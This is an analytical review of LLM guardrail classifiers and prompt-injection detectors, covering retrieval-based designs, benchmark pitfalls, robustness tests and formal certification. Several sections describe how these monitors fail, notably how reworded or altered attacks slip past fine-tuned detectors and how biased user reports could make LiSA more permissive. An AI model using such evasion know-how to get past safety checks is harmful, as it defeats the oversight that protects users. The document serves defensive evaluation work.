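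The audit tries a repair for each cause. The first adds another bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples, all longer than 512 tokens, which the system uses for any message above 256 tokens. The second replaces MiniLM with an encoder that can read 32,768 tokens. The third records the LLM's activations at every 256th token, scores each position separately and averages the two highest scores. The embedding branch does the same with overlapping pieces of the text.

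These are the results on Aegis prompts of more than 1,000 tokens:

| Setup | Activation | Embedding | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| One bank, half short and half long | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate short and long banks | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate banks and new encoder | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Separate banks, new encoder and several positions | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

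The repairs raise the activation branch's score from 0.554 to 0.828, but the embedding branch scores higher in every row, and the fused score is never higher than the embedding score alone. On this test, a developer would do best with the oldest and simplest part of the system, a kNN vote on MiniLM embeddings, after adding some long examples to the bank.

The first 256 tokens are enough for the encoder to classify these long prompts because the harmful topic runs through the whole text, and pieces from the beginning, middle and end are about equally informative. If a long document had just one harmful request near the end, MiniLM's input would not include it.

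The mixed bank gets nearly all of the fused gain without extra labelling, since it still has only 100 examples. However, it lowered the fused AUROC on short prompts by about 0.02 with Qwen3.5 and 0.05 with Gemma 4. Separate banks avoid this loss but need 200 examples.

On HaluBench, the embedding branch is close to chance at every length, even for short inputs that fit within MiniLM's length limit. An answer and its contradiction mention the same things, so their embeddings are probably similar. Once the bank includes longer examples, combining the branches gives worse results than the activation branch alone. The score drops from 0.853 to 0.837 on medium inputs with a mixed bank, and from 0.607 to 0.515 on long inputs with separate banks. The fusion rule uses only how lopsided the vote is, so it can't detect that one branch is uninformative.

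The audit recommends separate banks as the default, but they reduced the activation branch's AUROC on medium HaluBench inputs from 0.710 to 0.649. Those inputs start at 257 tokens, and the system compares them with examples longer than 512 tokens.

Each length group had only 248 to 300 inputs, so most of the AUROC figures have a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.05. The drop on long inputs and the main repairs are well outside that margin, but the difference between the mixed and separate banks on long Aegis prompts (0.876 against 0.886 for the fused score) is within it.

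### Class-RAG: stored examples as context

Class-RAG, Meta's classifier from 2024, takes retrieved examples as input along with the message. Meta fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on about 61,000 prompts for image generators, each paired with the two closest safe and two closest unsafe examples from a library of 7,050. Meta built the library by grouping similar prompts and keeping the most central one from each group.

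During training, the classifier learned to give its label first, then cite the entries it had used and explain its reasoning. In deployment, it outputs only the label, which saves time. Class-RAG still needs training, but the aim is to train it once and make later corrections by editing the library.

Meta tested this by applying the classifier to two unfamiliar datasets, I2P++ and UD, and adding entries from their validation sets to the bank. The table shows AUPRC on unaltered prompts.

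| Entries added to the library | I2P++ | UD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.966 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.973 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.977 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.985 |

More than half of the gain on I2P++ came from the first 212 entries in the bank, and the score was still rising at 1,691 entries. Retrieving more entries per prompt helped too, but less: AUPRC was 0.791 with four entries and 0.839 with eight. Each extra entry also makes the input longer.

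The original library seems to have been worse than having no library. Without retrieved examples, AUPRC was 0.377 on I2P++ and 0.959 on UD, both higher than in the table's first row. Irrelevant neighbours can worsen the predictions of a classifier that has learned to rely on retrieved examples, much as RigorLLM's small bank lowered its ranking performance.

The gain on I2P++ may also not carry over to other data. The dataset's unsafe prompts come from one collection and its safe prompts are captions of ordinary photographs, so the new entries could help the classifier recognise captions rather than harmless requests. Meta didn't retrain a classifier on the same 1,691 examples for comparison, so the experiment shows that a library can adapt a classifier, but not whether it does so as well as retraining.

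Another experiment measured how closely the classifier follows its library. The team reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The classifier changed its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" on 99.5% of the safe test prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. *Class-RAG* attributes the difference to Llama 3's safety training. So a developer can probably fix a missed harmful prompt by adding an unsafe entry, but adding a safe entry may do little to stop a false alarm.

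### LiSA: rules written from reported mistakes

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, store general rules as well as individual cases. Their system, developed mainly at Google, works in a daily cycle:

1. A general-purpose language model decides whether to allow or refuse each request. Users report mistakes, along with the decision they think was right.
2. At the end of the day, a stronger model turns the reports into at most three broad rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing. The system merges rules with similar embeddings.
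3. The system also groups similar reported cases. If a group contains both labels, it writes narrow rules that describe how the allowed cases differ from the refused ones.
4. For a new request, it retrieves up to two rules of each kind and adds them to the language model's prompt, with some similar past cases. If no usable rule turns up, the model decides without help.

One broad rule allows people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. Under two narrow rules, telling others that a man named Ben went to a lecture is acceptable if it was an ordinary public lecture but not if it was a meeting of a radical fringe group.

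A broad rule affects decisions only after it has enough evidence behind it. If *s* reports support the rule and *c* contradict it, its confidence is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution, which describes how accurate the rule could plausibly be given those counts. With no contradictions, this simplifies to

confidence = 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1))

A rule scores 0.22 with one supporting report, 0.549 with four and 0.61 with five. The threshold is 0.55, so a rule needs five supporting reports if none contradict it, and about seven if one does. A simple accuracy rate would be 100% after a single supporting report.

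Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two sets of privacy decisions and one set of harmful tasks for AI agents, over five or ten simulated days. The table gives the average macro F1 on separate test cases after the final day, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite making the decisions. The last two columns show results when the team randomly reversed some of the reported labels.

| Method | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
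|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Retrieved past cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| Broad rules without an evidence threshold | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

When all the reports are correct, removing the narrow rules lowers F1 the most, from 96.2 to 93.1, while removing the evidence threshold lowers it only to 95.9. When 20% of the reports are wrong, removing the threshold lowers F1 from 91.7 to 85.4. A threshold based on simple accuracy gives 88.3, so taking the number of reports into account helps.

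How well the rules work depends heavily on the model that writes them. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Flash-Lite as the rule writer reduced F1 from 96.2 to 91.5. The stronger model takes little compute because it processes only reported mistakes, at roughly 2,700 tokens each.

The evidence counts are unreliable because they include unrelated reports. When the system creates a rule, it counts every report from that day with the same label as support and every other report as a contradiction, even if the report is about something else. Suppose nine of a day's ten reports are false alarms. Any new rule to allow something starts with nine supports and one contradiction. Its confidence is 0.64, so it takes effect immediately, even if only one of the ten reports was relevant to it. A sensible new rule to refuse something starts with one support and nine contradictions, so the system ignores it.

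This could matter more in real use than it did in the tests, where the simulation reported every mistake. Someone who asks for harmful help and gets it has no reason to report it, so most real reports would probably be about false alarms. LiSA might then become steadily more permissive. The LiSA paper acknowledges that real reports may be systematically biased, but its noise experiments cover only random errors.

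### How each design handles corrections and wrong labels

| | Voting (kNNGuard) | Retrieved context (Class-RAG) | Induced rules (LiSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | About 100 labelled prompts, and an LLM whose activations the developer can read | A classifier trained to use examples, and a library that resembles the traffic | Reports with the right labels, and a strong language model to write rules |
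| How fast a correction takes effect | Seconds after labelling | Minutes to hours, by Meta's estimate | At the next refresh, if there is enough evidence |
| What a wrong label does | Shifts the scores of nearby messages | Can decide the label of a close match, especially if the wrong label is "unsafe" | Can affect many messages through a general rule |

A fast update doesn't guarantee a fix. Suppose kNNGuard misses a harmful message because all 13 neighbours are safe, each at a distance of 0.7. The developer adds a paraphrase of the message to the bank as an unsafe example, at a distance of 0.1. Its weight is 10, and the 12 remaining safe neighbours have a combined weight of 17.1, so the score rises from 0 to only 0.37. A second paraphrase at the same distance would raise it to 0.56, enough to flag the message at a threshold of 0.5. (This assumes that the distances are the same in every layer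 and that the embedding branch doesn't overrule the result.)

The same averaging limits the damage from a wrong label. If all 13 neighbours are about equally far away, one wrong label changes the score by 0.08, which matters only when the vote is close. But each layer scores a message using 13 of the bank's 100 examples, so a wrong label on an average example slightly changes the scores of 13% of all messages in that layer.

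Class-RAG uses only four entries at a time, so each one has more influence. A language model wrote the explanations to fit the labels, so a wrong label comes with an argument that can make it more persuasive. In an example from *Class-RAG*, a sentence about a surgeon performing delicate surgery is labelled "unsafe" on the grounds that it may glorify self-harm, while an almost identical sentence is labelled "safe". The classifier then learns from a third sentence about a surgeon, which is labelled "unsafe" with the first entry as its justification.

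In the LiSA experiments, wrong labels did more harm when the system used broad rules than when it retrieved past cases. With 20% wrong reports, F1 fell by 2.8 points for retrieved cases and by 7.9 for broad rules without an evidence threshold. A wrong rule can apply to many different requests, while a wrong case causes errors only on similar ones. LiSA's evidence threshold reduces this risk for broad rules, but narrow rules have no threshold, so one wrong report next to one correct report is enough to create a pair of narrow rules about a distinction that doesn't exist.

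A developer can check all 100 entries in a kNNGuard bank by hand, and should recheck them whenever the policy changes. Doing the same for the 7,050 entries in Class-RAG's bank is much harder. WANN, a general nearest-neighbour method from Ledig's laboratory at the University of Bamberg, estimates how likely each stored label is to be correct and gives entries with low estimates less weight in the vote. A developer could also use these estimates to decide which entries to check first, although correctly labelled hard negatives might get low estimates too.

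## How far can a reported benchmark gain be trusted?

A gain of one or two points of F1 on a single test set is weak evidence that a guardrail classifier has improved. Chance differences between training runs, wrong labels in the test set or a lucky choice of settings can produce a gain that small. A gain of ten points is harder to attribute to these causes, but it may hold only for messages that resemble the training data, and it can hide a large rise in false alarms.

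### What the common test sets contain

Most published gains were measured on some combination of ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. These sets differ in where the messages came from and what counts as unsafe.

ToxicChat consists of the opening messages people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, during two weeks in spring 2023. Lin and colleagues split the 10,166 messages at random into a training half and a test half. Two of the four researchers reviewed each hand-labelled message, and the group discussed every disagreement. Jailbreak attempts, which they counted as toxic even when the wording looked harmless, make up about a quarter of the toxic messages.

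OpenAI's set comes from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and from text written by language models. Markov and colleagues labelled it under a policy with five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The policy explicitly allows hate speech quoted for commentary, neutral descriptions of violence, and sex education.

WildGuardMix combines synthetic and human-written examples. According to *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the dataset, its test part concentrates on harder adversarial prompts and on refusals. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 has twelve categories, which cover subjects such as drugs that OpenAI's five categories omit. A question about whether injecting drugs gives a quicker high is unsafe under a policy like Aegis 2.0's but fits none of OpenAI's categories well. A classifier that applied one policy perfectly would therefore still lose points on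 a test set built for another.

### Training on one set and testing on another

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained their classifier, ARBITER, separately on three of these sets and tested each version on all three. ARBITER is a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, it writes the best case that the prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a short comparison. It then labels the prompt and, if the label is unsafe, lists the phrases that make it so.

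ARBITER's training loss averages the errors within each part of the output, then adds the averages with a weight of 1 for the label and 0.1 for the reasoning. The usual loss averages the errors over all tokens. Suppose an output has 100 tokens, one of them the label, and the model gives the right label a probability of 0.1. That mistake adds 2.30 / 100 = 0.023 to the usual loss, but 2.30 to ARBITER's.

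*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, from the same team. LR-GUARD replaces the written reasoning with 32 special tokens that the model processes in one pass. Training pushes the model's internal states at those tokens towards ARBITER's states as it generates its reasoning. The table also includes LEG, an earlier encoder from two of the same researchers. All scores are F1.

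| Classifier | Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG (large) | Aegis 2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| LEG (large) | WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| LEG (large) | ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |
| ARBITER | Aegis 2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| ARBITER | WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ARBITER | ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| LR-GUARD | Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
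| LR-GUARD | WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| LR-GUARD | ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On every test set, the version of the classifier trained on that set's own data scores 5 to 13 points higher than the next-best version. This gap is larger than the gains from most methods in the earlier sections, so a comparison between two classifiers means little unless both had the same access to data from the test's source.

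Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER beats GuardReasoner, which was trained on data from all three sources, on all three tests. But each win comes from a different version of ARBITER, and a deployer would normally run only one. The best single version of ARBITER averages 81.1 over the three tests, while GuardReasoner's largest model averages 82.3.

### Why one classifier scores 89 and 69

LEG's drop from 87.7 on WildGuardMix to 61.7 on ToxicChat looks like a failure on unfamiliar messages. Some of it is, since LEG reaches 78.6 on ToxicChat after training there. But F1 also depends on how many of the test messages are unsafe. Islam and colleagues publish enough error rates to see this effect in ARBITER, and the rates are precise enough to work out the size of each test set. These are the results from one training run on WildGuardMix:

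| Test set | Prompts | Unsafe | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 | 54% | 92% | 38% | 82 | 70 |
| WildGuardMix | 1,725 | 44% | 86% | 6% | 89 | 61 |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 7% | 88% | 5% | 69 | 13 |

ARBITER catches a slightly larger share of unsafe prompts on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix, and it flags a slightly smaller share of safe ones. Its F1 on ToxicChat is still 20 points lower, because ToxicChat has 13 safe prompts for every unsafe one. At that ratio, a false positive rate of 5% produces 245 false alarms alongside 318 correct flags. If 44% of ToxicChat's prompts were unsafe, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 90. On Aegis 2.0, ARBITER's F1 is 82 even though it flags more than a third of the safe prompts.

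The effect of the training data is easier to see within a single test set. On ToxicChat, the version trained on WildGuardMix misses 44 unsafe prompts and raises 245 false alarms, while the version trained on ToxicChat misses 35 and raises 107. Most of the extra errors from training on a different dataset are therefore false alarms, and a higher threshold might remove some of them.

Scores for the same tool can also differ greatly between papers. Lin and colleagues measured an F1 of 20.6 for OpenAI's moderation tool on ToxicChat in 2023, while the ARBITER paper lists 61.4 on what appears to be a later release of the same data. The tool, its threshold or the labels must have changed, so a new method's lead over a published baseline may be partly due to such changes.

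### What F1 hides when unsafe messages are rare

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small classifier for prompt injection, and tested it after each pass through the training data. About half of the 8,002 test items contain attacks.

| Passes | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6% | 0.05% | 93.4 | 0.990 |
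| 2 | 90.7% | 2.6% | 93.8 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 92.9% | 4.7% | 94.1 | 0.991 |

A developer using F1 to choose would pick the version after three passes. It detects 5 percentage points more attacks than the version after one pass, but raises about 90 times as many false alarms. F1 still rises slightly because attacks are so common in the test. If one item in 1,000 contained an attack, roughly 64% of the flags would be correct after one pass and 2% after three. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it averages over all false positive rates, and very low ones make up only a tiny part of the range.

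The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. The first section's example classifier, tested on 223 unsafe and 777 safe prompts, had a recall of 72%, a false positive rate of 5.1% and a precision of 80%. In a million messages of which 1,000 are unsafe, it would flag about 717 unsafe messages and 51,000 safe ones, so its precision would be only 1.4%. To reach 50% precision, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%.

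A test with 777 safe prompts can't confirm a rate that low. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or almost 4,000 false flags in a million messages. Real traffic may be easier than the test, since most of it doesn't look harmful, but a deployer can only find out by checking flags on their own traffic.

### How many test prompts are enough?

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of 223 unsafe test prompts. The 95% margin of error on its recall is

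1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 223) = 0.052

or about 5 points, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 85%. A margin of 1 point would take about 6,100 unsafe prompts. At ToxicChat's rate of 7%, someone would have to label roughly 86,000 messages to find that many.

Testing two classifiers on the same prompts gives a more precise comparison, because only the prompts on which they disagree matter. Say the old version catches 178 of the 223 and the new one catches 185, a gain of 3 points. If the new version catches seven prompts that the old one missed and loses none, the gain is probably real, since chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 1.6% of the time. If it catches 16 that the old one missed but loses 9, the margin of error on the 3-point gain is more than 4 points, and there may be no improvement. Recall is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart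 unless the paper publishes the disagreements.

Some published differences amount to only a few prompts. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones. Islam and colleagues report a false positive rate of 4.0% for LR-GUARD (10 of the 250 safe prompts) and 4.8% for ARBITER (12 of 250), and they interpret the difference as better recognition of harmless prompts.

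### Wrong labels in the test

ToxicChat's annotators agreed on 96% of 720 trial messages, but only about 52 of the messages were toxic. If the 96% is a simple share of messages, the annotators disagreed on 28. Markov and colleagues warn that agreement can look arbitrarily high when nearly everything is safe. For each category, their auditors instead check ten messages that annotators marked as undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 0.5. They then compute the annotators' F1, treating the auditors' labels as correct.

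Wrong labels distort F1 more when unsafe messages are rare. If 1% of the safe labels in ToxicChat's test half were wrong, a perfect classifier would appear to raise 47 false alarms and would score an F1 of 94. The same error rate on WildGuardMix would lower its F1 by less than a point. If a test set like ToxicChat had that error rate, a classifier that improved from 94 to 96 on it would probably have learned the annotators' mistakes.

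Of the first 7,599 messages in ToxicChat, 4,668 were not labelled by hand. Lin and colleagues accepted them as safe because Google's Perspective tool gave them a very low toxicity score. Few of these labels are likely to be wrong, because the rule would have missed only one of 48 toxic messages in the trial. However, scores are harder to compare, because Lin and colleagues tested classifiers only on the messages that people had labelled, while the ARBITER results cover the whole test half. The extra messages are all labelled safe, so any flag on them counts as a false alarm.

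### Test data that leaks into training

Data augmentation adds a way for test data to leak into the training set. Suppose a developer writes four variants of every message, then randomly assigns 80% of the enlarged set to training and 20% to testing. The chance that none of the other four versions of a test message is in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The test would mostly measure whether the classifier recognises paraphrases of messages it was trained on. Splitting the data first and augmenting only the training part prevents this.

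However the data is split, test prompts can leak into the synthetic examples if the language model that writes them was trained on the test set. ToxicChat has been public since 2023, and such a model could reproduce parts of it without anyone noticing. Searching the synthetic examples for close matches to test prompts would at least catch near-copies.

Developers also leak information when they choose settings by test score. For example, RigorLLM used a different kNN weight for each test set, and Qwen3Guard's headline average uses whichever mode scored higher on each. The more settings a team tries, the more the best score tends to overstate the real gain. If 20 versions of a classifier are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them will on average score 1.9 points above the mean.

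Islam and colleagues tried 27 variations of ARBITER's loss weights on development data from Aegis 2.0, and F1 ranged from 87.0 to 88.7. The best variation was 0.5 points above the average. If scores differ between variations as much as ARBITER's do between training runs, chance alone would give the best one a lead of about 0.6 points. The team kept the weights it had chosen by intuition, partly to avoid overfitting, and these scored 87.9. Reporting the best variation would have added 0.7 points, but that gain might well have disappeared on new data.

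### Variation between training runs

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so each run gives a slightly different classifier. The differences tend to grow when the test messages are unlike the training data, so a single run tends to be least reliable in the tests that matter most to a deployer with unfamiliar traffic. Lin and colleagues trained each version of their small encoder five times and tested it on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat itself had a standard deviation of 1.2 in F1. The version trained on ConvAbuse, a set of abusive conversations with older chatbots, averaged 51.6 with a standard deviation of 8.0, so one run could easily score 44 and the next 60.

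ARBITER varies much less. After training on WildGuardMix, its standard deviation is 0.2 points on the WildGuardMix test set and 0.8 on ToxicChat. These figures come from only three runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about six times the reported one.

LR-GUARD scores higher than ARBITER in six of the nine combinations of training and test set, but the average difference is only 0.2 points. On the ToxicChat test set, its 1.4-point lead after training on ToxicChat is large compared with the variation between runs, but its 1.3-point lead after training on WildGuardMix is not.

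### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published in June 2026, avoids some of these problems by running many classifiers under one procedure. The company gave each classifier the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardMix and 450 from XSTest. It did not test them on responses. It averaged the F1 scores from the three datasets with equal weight, so each XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. The company also reports recall and the share of safe prompts let through, and it concludes that no single classifier is best for every product.

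Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers in it. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt template, so others can check much of the work. The suite also leaves out Aegis 2.0, on which NVIDIA's classifiers might have had an advantage. But WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, so a third of its average score comes from the same source as its training data.

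The choice of policy text could also affect the ranking. NVIDIA's classifiers used NVIDIA's documented templates or built-in formats, while Artificial Analysis wrote policies for three other families that need them. It told IBM's Granite Guardian to treat jailbreak attempts as unsafe, but its policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't mention them. ToxicChat counts jailbreaks as toxic, so gpt-oss-safeguard could lose recall there by following its policy correctly. Artificial Analysis calls the exercise exploratory, and the results are more useful for choosing which classifiers to test than which to deploy.

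### What a fair ablation needs

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. In ARBITER's ablation, the full method beats a version trained with the usual loss and no written reasoning by 1.5 points on average across the six tests with unfamiliar data, with results from 3.2 points worse to 6.3 better. Islam and colleagues didn't train a version with the new loss and no reasoning, so the gain may come from the loss alone. They did train a version with the new loss and ordinary reasoning, and ARBITER beats it on all six tests, by 1.7 points on average. This is decent evidence that arguing both sides is better than ordinary reasoning.

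For data augmentation, four training sets would separate the main explanations:

| Training set | What the gain over the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Original examples | |
| plus repeated originals | Extra training steps |
| plus the same number of ordinary synthetic examples instead | New text |
| plus the same number of hard examples instead | Difficulty |

The last three sets need the same balance of safe and unsafe examples, or a change in balance could look like a gain in recall. The synthetic and hard examples should pass the same label checks. Each version needs several training runs. Sreedhar and colleagues' gain from hard examples was 0.7 points, and scores from similar runs of their classifier had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A team would need about eight runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 0.7-point gain.

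A team should compare an ensemble with its best single member at the same false positive rate, choosing the thresholds and weights once on validation data and keeping them fixed for every test set. Averaging two copies of one classifier from different training runs would be a useful control, since it shows how much of the gain comes from smoothing out random variation and how much from combining members that work differently. If one member is a kNN predictor, the team should also compare the ensemble with a single classifier fine-tuned on the examples in the reference bank.

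Gains from augmentation or ensembling should be measured on at least one test set from a source that was not used for training, generating examples or choosing settings. If a paper also reported the number of misses and false alarms on that set, along with AUPRC, deployers could recalculate precision for the share of unsafe messages in their own traffic.

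## Do the gains hold on altered messages, and what do they cost?

People who want harmful output can reword a message until the guardrail classifier fails to flag it, so a score on fixed test prompts may overstate the protection. In published tests, some classifiers that did very well on familiar prompts missed most of the altered ones. Few of these tests compare the same classifier with and without data augmentation or ensembling, so they are more useful for measuring the problem than for choosing a method to reduce it.

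The extra work each method requires is clearer. Data augmentation takes work before deployment but adds no time per message, while ensembling adds work for every message.

### Perfect on the original prompts, 15% on altered ones

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on an existing set of prompt injection attacks. They then changed the content of the malicious prompts but kept the structure of the task, and tested the classifier again.

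| Classifier | Test prompts | Malicious prompts missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Original | 59% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning | Original | 0% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning | Altered | 85% | 0% |

With only 100 altered malicious prompts, the 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points, but the drop is far larger.

The classifier probably learned surface features, such as words common in the original attacks. Suppose every unsafe training prompt contains one of a few stock phrases and no safe prompt does. A classifier that relies only on those phrases has a loss close to zero, so further training hardly changes it, and it fails when the phrases change. Wang and colleagues also found that much simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression, could reach an F1 above 93 on known attacks, which suggests that telling those attacks from safe prompts takes little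 understanding of the requests.

The experiment leaves some doubt about what fine-tuning did. The team doesn't describe separate training and test prompts for the original set, so the perfect score may partly reflect the model memorizing individual prompts. They also didn't test the original Prompt Guard 2 on the altered prompts. It might have missed 85% of them too, in which case fine-tuning neither helped nor hurt on altered attacks. All the results are for one threshold, and since there were no false alarms, there may have been room to lower it and catch more attacks.

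A second comparison in the same paper covers several detectors and three test sets. DataSentinel is a fine-tuned detector whose training included simulated attackers. PromptArmor and PromptSleuth use a general-purpose LLM. PromptSleuth has the LLM summarise the tasks the application allows and the tasks in the user's message, in two to five words each. PromptSleuth then flags the message if any of its tasks is unrelated to the allowed ones. The summaries discard most of the original wording, so rewording the message should matter less.

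| Detector | DataSentinel's test set, missed / false alarms | PromptSleuth's test set, missed / false alarms | AgentDojo, missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0% / 0% | 67% / 5% | 49% / 0% |
| PromptArmor | 4% / 1% | 8% / 9% | 12% / 4% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 14% | 5% / 3% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 3% / 2% |

DataSentinel shows the same pattern as Prompt Guard 2, with no errors on its own test set and many misses elsewhere. The paper reports that DataSentinel misses 67% of attacks on the new test set, but the exact figure is uncertain. The miss rates for the set's three difficulty levels are 0%, 55% and 28%, so the overall rate should be no higher than 55%.

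PromptSleuth's near-perfect result comes from a test set its own team built, so AgentDojo, an older benchmark from other researchers, is probably a fairer guide. The method suits applications with a narrow purpose. A general chatbot allows almost any task, so hardly any request would count as unrelated, and a harmful one would get through.

*Reflex-Guard* tests a system that detects harmful prompts by classifying prompt embeddings. The team tried three kinds of altered harmful prompts absent from the training data. At the default threshold of 0.25, the system caught all 60 prompts of the first kind, all 100 of the second and none of the 60 of the third. The team claims that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 prompts of the third kind, with no false alarms among 2,000 safe prompts.

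That claim doesn't fit the other figures in the paper. The missed prompts mostly scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would still have missed them. The highest score among the safe prompts was supposedly 0.027, yet the classifier's precision at a threshold of 0.25 was 95.2%, which means that about one flag in 20 was a safe prompt scoring at least 0.25. The failure at the default threshold is a useful warning, but the lower threshold isn't a remedy developers can rely on. The team also found it by looking at the attack prompts, which a deployer can't do with an attack nobody has seen.

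Surface features cause false alarms too. In a sample of GLiGuard's errors that Zaratiana and colleagues read through, many false alarms came from a single alarming word in a harmless message. GLiGuard flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the benchmark's labels, such as "How much is a fatal dose?", which was labelled safe and which GLiGuard flagged.

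A test of robustness needs safe messages altered in the same way as the unsafe ones. RigorLLM's test on adversarial additions had no such safe messages. To find out whether augmentation helps, a team could train one classifier with reworded examples and one without, then test both on a type of alteration that neither has seen. If the same program reworded the training and test messages, the classifier might learn only to recognise that program's style.

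### What a formal guarantee covers

Testing covers only the messages that testers think of. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a classifier flags every point in a region of embeddings. They trained three guardrail classifiers on Aegis 2.0, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each turns a prompt into an embedding *x* and computes the prompt's score as σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function.

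The proof has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 known toxic prompts through the classifier and record their embeddings.
2. Draw a box around them. For each position *i* in the embedding, the box runs from the lowest value *l*ᵢ to the highest value *u*ᵢ. The team first rotates the axes so that the box fits more tightly, which doesn't affect the scores.
3. Find the lowest raw score anywhere in the box, which is the sum of the smaller of *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ over all positions, plus *b*.
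4. Apply the sigmoid function. If the result is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

The proof is exact because each position contributes separately to the raw score, and the sigmoid always increases with that score. The proof also takes very little computation.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −1. Two toxic prompts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 1), which score 0.73 and 0.98. The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first position and from 0 to 1 in the second. Its lowest-scoring corner is (1, 1), with a raw score of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and a final score of 0.50. The method therefore certifies the whole box at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.6, even though the classifier still flags both prompts at 0.6 and there may be no message whose embedding is (1, 1).

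The single large box failed for all three classifiers. It was bound to fail because it contained toxic prompts that each classifier had already missed. The lowest score among the 10,000 toxic prompts was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. Ordinary testing would have found those errors. The team also drew smaller boxes around clusters of similar prompts. At least some of these failed for every classifier, but the paper gives only one verdict per classifier, so it is unclear how many. The known misses may not explain all of these failures, because the clustering method can leave stray prompts outside every box.

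Even a successful proof would cover only some toxic prompts. Llama's box, built from 9,900 toxic prompts, contained 23% of another 100. Using several smaller boxes raised this share to 28% at best.

Kezins and colleagues also tried a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They fitted one or more bell curves to the embeddings of the toxic prompts and calculated how much of the distribution scores above the threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a raw score of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. If the raw scores of toxic prompts have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, about 79% of the curve lies above 1.39.

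The table compares this certified share with results on 100 toxic and 100 safe test prompts. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier and threshold | Certified share | Toxic prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT, 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2, 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
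| Llama, 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

The lower thresholds catch every toxic test prompt because the team set them at the lowest score among those prompts. BERT has a certified share of 100%, but it also flags 59% of the safe prompts. The certified share ignores safe messages, so GPT-2 scores higher on it than Llama despite being clearly the worse classifier.

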